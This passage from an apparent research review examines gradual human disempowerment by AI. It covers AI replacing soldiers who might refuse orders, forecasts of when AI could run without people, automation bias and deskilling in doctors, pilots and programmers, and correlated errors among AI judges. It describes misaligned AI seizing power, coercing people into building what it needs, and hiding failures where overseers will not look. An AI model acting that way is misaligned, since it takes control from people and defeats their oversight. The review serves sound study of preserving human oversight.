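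Kulveit and colleagues respond that these protections also rely on people. Human officials carry out policy, and judges and police interpret and enforce the law. If AI systems take over those jobs, a vote or a share certificate has force only if the systems act on it. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would solve an economic problem but make a political one worse, because people would depend on the government for their living while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue.

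This response shows only that legal rights could fail. Pensioners have allies among younger workers who expect to retire, and a population without work would have no such allies. But it would be far larger than today's retired population, and its members would all share an interest in keeping their income. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for giving too little detail about the social processes they add to technical accounts of AI risk. The criticism is fair here, because Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how far a government's reliance on income tax would have to fall before the government stopped responding to voters, or how long laws and habits would delay the change.

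The loss of incentive seems mainly gradual, since tax revenue from wages would shrink job by job. The loss could begin while people still hold the jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values even though a person is still involved in all of it.

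The decline may not be steady, though. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages first rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. The early rise fits the economic models in which the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Rising wages could therefore hide the coming loss of leverage, which could happen while people still do some of the work.

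There may also be a threshold beyond which people cannot regain lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People could lose influence for decades and still be able to win it back through strikes, protests or revolt. They might lose one of the last of these means when the security forces no longer include anyone who could side with protesters.

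### Refusal as a check on power

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even totalitarian governments are limited by their need for people to carry out orders. A ruler who wants to arrest thousands of opponents needs soldiers and officials to pass on the order, drive the vans and guard the prisoners, and any of them may refuse. A government that mistreats the population from which it recruits its soldiers also risks a coup, or an uprising that the soldiers do nothing to stop. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might allow a government to stop protests before they grow.

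Needing people's cooperation often fails to restrain institutions. Soldiers and officials have carried out many atrocities, and managers can overrule people who object, as they did with an automated welfare scheme in Australia. But someone planning a coup doesn't know in advance who will refuse, and the risk that someone will refuse grows with the number of people the plan needs.

In an invented example, a coup fails if any of 100 military units refuses to cooperate. Each human unit has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The plotters then replace human units with machines that all run the same AI model. The model also has a 5% chance of refusing, but all its copies make the same decision.

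| Human units | Automated units | Chance that every unit obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 7% |
| 10 | 90 | 57% |
| 1 | 99 | 90% |
| 0 | 100 | 95% |

The model is as likely to refuse as any human unit, but the protection disappears because the plotters need only one decision to go their way instead of 100. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top models, about ten minds decide almost everything. With ten independent models running ten units each, the chance of complete obedience in the example would be 60%. The example's figure for complete obedience among 100 human units is probably too low, since real soldiers influence one another's decisions to refuse.

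Most of the protection in this example has gone by the time ten human units remain, and replacing the last one adds only 5 percentage points, so the problem is gradual. But real coups don't need unanimous obedience. If 60 units are enough to seize power, then once 60 automated units obey, the other 40 can't stop the coup by refusing. This threshold would come before the last person is replaced, as soon as the machines can overpower the people who refuse. The last person is decisive only where the plan can't go ahead without them, for example if a missile launch requires an officer to turn a key.

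Developers could also build machines to refuse unlawful orders. Identical decisions would then be an advantage. If the shared model refused 99% of the time, a fully automated force would obey in 1% of cases, a result nearly as good as that of 100 independent human units. The machines would also have no families for a dictator to threaten.

This safeguard would depend on who controls the software. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker could be one software update or hack away from commanding large numbers of robots. A commander with legitimate access could also use an update to stop the machines from refusing unlawful orders. Plotters could also split an unlawful plan into orders that each look lawful. Some governments may not want machines that refuse, since Kulveit and colleagues say that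 one attraction of AI for a state is the absence of officials who challenge authority out of personal conviction.

Testing would be difficult too, because developers can't yet reliably specify a model's values, as Kokotajlo noted. A machine that can refuse a criminal order might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down. Machine refusal could therefore replace human refusal only if no single commander could change the rules and outsiders could check how the machines respond to orders designed to look harmless.

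### AI that needs people to keep running

The physical argument concerns *misaligned* AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. AI systems run on chips that need electricity, cooling and replacement, and people run the power plants, mines and factories that provide these. If a misaligned AI killed everyone, it would soon shut down too. So as long as it needs to keep running to achieve its goals, it has a reason to keep at least some people alive.

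This restraint lasts only until AI is self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed self-sufficiency in January 2026 as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence". Her test is whether an AI population could keep making copies of itself, up to physical limits, if every human suddenly died.

To avoid shutting down, the AI systems would have to use robots to repair power lines, data centres and the robots themselves. At first they could make more copies of themselves by running their software more efficiently on the same chips. To grow further, they would need new hardware, which would mean mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and constructing buildings and power sources. They would eventually have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against dangers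 such as geomagnetic storms.

Self-sufficiency depends on what people have handed over as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might be able to run a power plant through robots, but if people still run all the power plants, it may not have enough robots in place when it needs them. Cotra doubts that this gap would last long, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, with regulation and other obstacles delaying them by no more than a couple of years. Her reasoning fits AI companies better than mines and power plants, which governments regulate more heavily.

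### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) divides the path to full automation into stages by how much output a sector would lose without people. So far, every major sector would lose 100%. Tractors and harvesters greatly increase yields, but they would stand idle if nobody could do any farm work.

A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already passed this point, because a human partner adds expense to a strong chess program without improving its play. The table gives invented outputs for each stage, where 100 is what people and AI produce together.

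| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

Cotra applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, the chain of chip factories, equipment makers and power plants that makes and runs AI. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote in April 2026 that AI research might already have reached adequacy and, if not, probably would within a couple of years. Parity would take roughly another two years. AI companies would then in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, so supremacy in research would follow within another year. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including how to control robots, from much less data. Automating AI production would then mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them.

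Adequacy in AI production falls short of self-sufficiency. Suppose 1,000 of an AI population's chips wear out each year. If the factories could make 200 a year without people, production would have reached adequacy, but the population would still shrink. It becomes self-sufficient only when the factories can replace chips faster than they fail, and the same applies to robots and power equipment. Supremacy comes much later. Cotra expects that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

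The physical argument therefore implies a threshold for human extinction. If one essential part or skill still comes only from people, an AI population can't outlive them for long, however much of the other work it does. But the threshold may be hard to identify. Cotra expects a period when people still do scattered tasks and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree about the date

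In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%, gives a median of 50 years, and sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Their first disagreement is about hands. Lee stresses that a human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, so picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. Robot makers may not yet know how to build a good hand, or they may not find it profitable. Cotra's view has some support in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), which mentions robots that do high-precision tasks with simple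 grippers because their software has improved. Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

Lee's stronger point is about repair. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week for a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying, even if it can do the job. Lee also cites sidewalk delivery robots, which are simpler. They already worked well six years before the discussion and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He suspects that maintenance and thin profits held them back. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn maintenance along with mining and construction.

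Durability also determines how many robots the world can keep in service. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that supplies of precision gears would currently limit production to about 500,000 a year. They think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, making 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable and 5–10 million would be plausible.

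At 10 million a year, making the first 100 million robots would take 10 years, or about 3 if production doubled every year. Adding the 3 years needed to reach 10 million a year gives 6 to 13 years from the surge in demand, which overlaps with Lee's estimate. But a constant 10 million a year sustains a fleet of 50 million if each robot lasts five years, and only about 190,000 if each lasts a week. Cotra's date is therefore consistent with the production figures, provided that someone soon builds a capable, durable robot. Better hands could also slow production, since very dexterous ones might triple the number of precision gears each robot needs.

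Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion of humanoid robot production. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. Robots that help build robots would speed this up, but only after people had built the first large batches of robots.

The last major dispute is over tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things like which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then because doing so is profitable, and that more general AI could work out the rest from textbooks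 and experiments. The profit motive is strong for chip factories, where demand from AI companies already strains supply, but weaker for the thousands of minor products those factories need.

Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from disagreement about whether machines will take over the last human tasks. Lee expects companies to buy cheap specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or unloading a self-driving truck. Cotra expects general-purpose machines to do the rest as well. Lee would therefore revise his forecast if humanoid robots spread quickly, and Cotra would revise hers if automation of any kind stalled. Cotra also thinks very capable AI could design tiny self-replicating machines based on biology, and so need few ordinary robots. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

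Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation and expects AI-controlled robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by 2027. Such robots would support Cotra's view that software is the main obstacle, but they would not show whether the hardware lasts.

### Holding power while still needing people

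Even if Lee is right about the date, AI's need for human physical labour offers limited protection, because an AI could take power long before it is self-sufficient. Human dictators depend on the labour of millions of people and still rule them. Cotra accepts that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while people still do essential physical tasks, and could manipulate or coerce people into building what the systems need to become self-sufficient.

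Cotra and Lee also discuss a version in which AI supplies all the expertise and tells people exactly what to do through cameras and earpieces they wear. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace people at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. An AI that could pay people to follow its instructions might not need force, since employees already follow instructions from software without knowing the purpose of the whole operation.

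*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, much sooner than Cotra expects AI to become self-sufficient. If both are right, AI could hold power for years while still needing people to keep its power plants running.

Those people's leverage would depend on how many of them there were and whether they could act together. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. If automation reduced that number to thousands or hundreds, an AI would need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers, and its dependence on them would no longer protect anyone else. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone in Chile. The problem of control over people therefore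 grows gradually as physical dependence weakens, even though self-sufficiency is a threshold for extinction.

People may also lose the ability to use their leverage. If robots do most repairs, few people will know how to restore essential services without them. Vermeer and colleagues raise this concern about recovery from a large attack with hijacked robots, but it applies equally to a strike or a shutdown aimed at an AI system. People would find it hard to cut off an AI that runs their water supply if they couldn't restore the supply themselves. Vermeer and colleagues recommend favouring specialised robots over general-purpose ones to limit what an attacker could do with them. This might also preserve some human repair work, since specialised machines leave more tasks for people.

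Physical dependence on people restrains an AI only if it understands that dependence and plans ahead. An AI might overlook the tacit knowledge that Lee describes, believe itself self-sufficient, and destroy people it still needed. A person who hijacks robots for an attack may not care whether the machines survive. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, count the people it still needs, and track that number over time to learn how much protection remains.

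## Studies of how well people check automated work and keep their skill

Researchers can measure how well people protect an automated process by giving them output that contains known errors and recording what they accept. The number of people the process still needs doesn't measure this. If researchers assign tools at random, such an experiment can show that a tool caused a change in accuracy. But experiments tend to be short, so they can't show what happens to a professional after years of routine checking. Studies of doctors and pilots cover longer periods, but their results have more than one possible explanation.

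### How often people accept wrong output

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants made an identification and could change it if an AI system disagreed. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but so may their age or how the academy selects them.

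Both rates are fairly low, perhaps because everyone had formed a view before seeing the AI's. A person who signs off finished work usually sees the machine's answer first. The experiment also covers only cases where people follow bad advice. It doesn't cover the other form of automation bias, where people overlook faults because the system raised no alarm.

Experienced people also miss automation's mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, although they had the information to catch the mistake. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review that found that automation bias affects experts too, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

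The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. Many sign-offs also make rejecting work harder than approving it, since approving takes one click while rejecting means writing an explanation and delaying a colleague.

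### When a person improves or worsens the joint result

People can do better with AI than alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether a case meets the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. With the assistant, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. Their confidence didn't rise significantly, so there was no sign that the assistant made them overconfident.

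That result compares assisted people with unassisted people. It doesn't measure whether a person improves on a machine working alone, which depends on how many errors the person catches and how many correct results they wrongly overturn. In an invented example, a reviewer catches 60% of an AI system's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions.

| AI errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors the reviewer catches | Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | Errors after review |
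|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but helps with the first system and does harm with the last. The harm is smaller if a reviewer who doubts a decision asks for a second look instead of reversing it. A reviewer may also be worth keeping in the last row if the 6 errors are disasters and the 20 are inconveniences.

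People may also interfere more as machines improve. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation. In one laboratory experiment, people using automation that was much better than them at the task felt they contributed too little and intervened more often than necessary. The review links such interventions to worse performance, especially when people have several tasks at once.

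So an organisation can have a sound reason to remove a reviewer from routine decisions. But it may also need people to do the work without the machine, and average accuracy while the machine is working doesn't account for that.

### Detection in colonoscopy after AI arrives

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen while the doctor looks.

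*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

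The study is observational, and all 19 doctors were exposed to AI, so there is no comparison group working without it in the same months. Other things changed in those months too. Poland suspended its colon cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from waiting lists. Their total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

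The patients may also have differed. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls. This can happen by chance alone, because a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually good one.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without AI, out of habit or lower motivation. Budzyń and colleagues mention a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they merely expected AI support, a change too quick to be forgetting. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may instead shift attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful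 only if the clinic fails to preserve the skills it needs when AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

The medical consequences are also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. These adenomas were rare enough that the study could have missed a real change.

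A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed doctors after they stopped using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
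|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided work declined, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline may therefore be real but temporary, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill.

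The Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting decline. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors also gained up to two years of practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after using it and found only the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, though growing experience could have hidden a loss there too. One study has found a decline and two have not, so skill loss from AI remains a plausible hypothesis in medicine.

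### Which skills pilots keep

Aviation has a much longer history of automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even though only 2 of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display off.

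The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. None of them practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer, and when they had to, they strayed from an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. In the test of hand flying, altitude errors averaged less than 1,000 feet.

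About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With full automation, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time, against 6.9% when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This suggests that people who actively follow the automation may keep more skill than those who don't. But the study didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

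Hand-flying skill can deteriorate too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots kept to the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter operationally, so their pilots could have lost some precision without failing the test.

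Automation only partly explains the long-haul pilots' results. They make just a few flights a month, so they would get little practice at landing even in a simpler aircraft. For keeping people as a backup, the cause matters less than the finding that a long career doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice.

### Learning to program with AI

Doctors and pilots learned their work before the automation arrived, but newcomers may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who knew Python but not Trio, an add-on for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI assistant, which was based on GPT-4o and could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

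Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, reports that the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them how Trio works.

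Scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
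| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used AI to understand the work did about as well as those who had no AI, but these subgroups were tiny. People also chose their own approach, so keener learners may have asked better questions. The quiz showed that AI can impair the first stage of learning, but it came minutes after the task, so it can't show whether the programmers would catch up after a few months on the job.

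The first two rows are probably closest to how people now work with AI agents, which write whole programs while a person watches or does something else. If junior staff learn this way, a company could become less able to check automated work as experienced staff leave, even if no one forgets anything.

### Rules that force people to practise

Some regulators set practice requirements themselves. US nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. According to Gan and Gan, those who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift duties under supervision before they return to work. Every year, all licensed operators also take an operating test and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary, because routine work doesn't teach them to handle rare events.

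US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This rule helps them keep some handling skill, but it doesn't require them to navigate without the flight computer or diagnose a failed instrument, the tasks that gave the pilots in the simulator more trouble.

In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. The summary of *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the FAA by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, gives an FAA estimate that automation is in use for 90% of flight time. The auditors found that the FAA was "not well positioned to determine how often" airline pilots fly by hand, according to Aviation Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline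 Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). The FAA also lacked an adequate process for assessing pilots' manual flying and their ability to monitor the automation.

Encouragement to practise is hard to enforce if nobody counts the practice. Airlines also had reasons to limit manual flying, since they required pilots to use the autopilot where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. Nuclear regulation avoids part of the enforcement problem because shifts are easy to count, although a shift spent watching a stable plant may teach little. Regulators in both industries concluded that a licence and years of experience were not enough, but this doesn't show how many accidents practice rules prevent.

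### Whether overseeing AI agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same decline threatens people who supervise AI agents, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and reasoning faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue, so the user starts to rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent will follow its stated plan, or that code is correct if it passes the automated tests. Users who read less closely understand less of the work, which makes the next review harder and the shortcuts more tempting.

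The decline could also affect the AI. Developers may train an agent on users' approvals, treating them as evidence that it did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect could also hide failures there. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not report observing it in a deployed system.

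Their remedies are partly for developers and partly for the organisations that use agents:

- An interface can make people record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask what evidence would change their mind.
- Limits on what an agent may do alone can save human attention for decisions that need it, and the agent can group related actions for one review.
- Supervisors can plant known errors in the agent's output. A reviewer who misses them takes a break, changes tasks or retrains.
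- Staff can regularly do the underlying work without AI, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work.
- Employers can keep the overseer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval, and drop targets that reward speed.

Several of these measures have drawbacks. Planting errors and timing reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may learn to score well without checking better. Grouping actions reduces interruptions, but each approval then covers more work, as in the AI chains that Demirer and colleagues modelled. Most of the measures also slow the process, so a company that is automating to save time may drop them.

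Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to follow and authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The Norwegian trial partly supports the objection, since doctors who stopped using AI did about as well as before, but they had used one stable tool for one narrow task.

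Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and activity logs would help, but they are less optimistic than those who expect these to solve the problem. They note that people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it offers one. Better logs would also not help a reviewer who is tired at the end of a long shift.

The third objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no one has demonstrated such reliability, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that a common method of making AI behave well relies on ratings from the same overstretched people. The objection is stronger than Mitchell and colleagues allow for routine decisions, where a fallible reviewer can worsen the results of a sufficiently accurate system, as in the invented example above.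 The objection is weaker for rare and serious failures, because a long record of good results gives little evidence about the next unusual case.

The position paper draws on research into other kinds of automation and on short studies of AI use. None of that research follows people who oversee agents for years. The studies of pilots and programming also suggest a narrower claim than the slogan, because people who stayed mentally engaged did better. Passive approval seems to be the main danger, and organisations can have people oversee AI in other ways.

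### What removing the last checker adds

The losses in these studies are gradual. People start paying less attention as soon as they trust the machine, and their unaided performance can decline before any checker has been replaced.

Removing people from a task entirely also removes the skill they still have, which may be a lot. Even if AI caused the entire decline in Poland, the doctors' unaided detection rate was still about four-fifths of what it had been. If the AI failed in a clinic where nobody could do the examination without it, the clinic would lose that remaining four-fifths too.

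Removing people from the work also ends these measurements of their skill. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a decline only because the clinics still did some examinations without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, which is impossible once nobody works without it. An organisation could still test former staff on planted errors, but only while it can find them and they agree to take part.

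Skill also becomes harder to regain once AI has taken over the last human tasks. A reactor operator who has been away can return by working 40 supervised hours because other people still run the plant and can supervise. The Norwegian doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout, so their results don't show how well skill survives when people stop doing the work altogether. None of these studies can measure the threshold problem of retraining after the last expert has left, because each tested people who were still doing the work or just starting to learn it.

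## Experiments on AI systems checking other AI systems

An organisation that removes its last human checker often gives the job to a second AI system. Researchers can test this arrangement by giving AI systems tasks with known answers and measuring precisely whether two systems fail on the same cases. But most of these experiments use short tasks such as multiple-choice questions, and none removes a person from a working organisation and measures the resulting harm.

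### Why a second checker may add little

In an invented example, two checkers examine the same work, and each misses 10% of the errors. The share that gets past both is

first checker's miss rate × second checker's miss rate on the errors the first one missed

| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Errors past both, out of 1,000 | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 10 | 1% |
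| 30% | 30 | 3% |
| 64% | 64 | 6.4% |
| 100% (the misses coincide) | 100 | 10% |

Tested alone, the second checker looks equally good in every row, because it always misses 10% of all errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right about 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, any two models would both be wrong on about 0.7% of pairs. Instead, when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, so two models were both wrong on about 5% of pairs.

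Weaker models shared fewer of their errors but still did worse. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges built from five small models that anyone can download. When one judge was wrong, another was also wrong 49% of the time, only 1.3 times the rate expected by chance. But the judges were right only 63% of the time, so two were wrong together on about 18% of pairs. So AI checking is improving as models improve, but by less than the gains in their individual accuracy suggest.

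### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, since some wrong answers would tempt anyone. But errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

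People seem to differ from one another more than models do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate to each other. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ 4.12). Adding more such models could never raise the total above about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.39). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on tasks of this kind. The comparison favours people, because the majority view of 100 people defined the right answer. However, the models were also worth only about two votes on a task with more definite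 answers.

In forecasting, too, AI models' errors were more correlated than people's. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

AI systems from different brands or with different designs can still make the same errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims they both misjudged. Two Qwen models of different sizes had less similar errors than that pair. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Shared training or ambiguous marking instructions could explain this.

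### Higher marks for similar models

A checker can also be too lenient towards models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

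Kim and colleagues describe how a judge model that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as right when another model gives it, and mark down models that answer correctly. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same provider. If a company has a strong model check a cheaper one from the same family, the check may overstate the cheaper model's accuracy. Both studies used models that are now old, and Goel and colleagues did not show that similarity causes the higher marks.

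### What mixing models gains

Using several different models helps. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs' outputs by majority vote. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the share of the possible gain fell below 30%.

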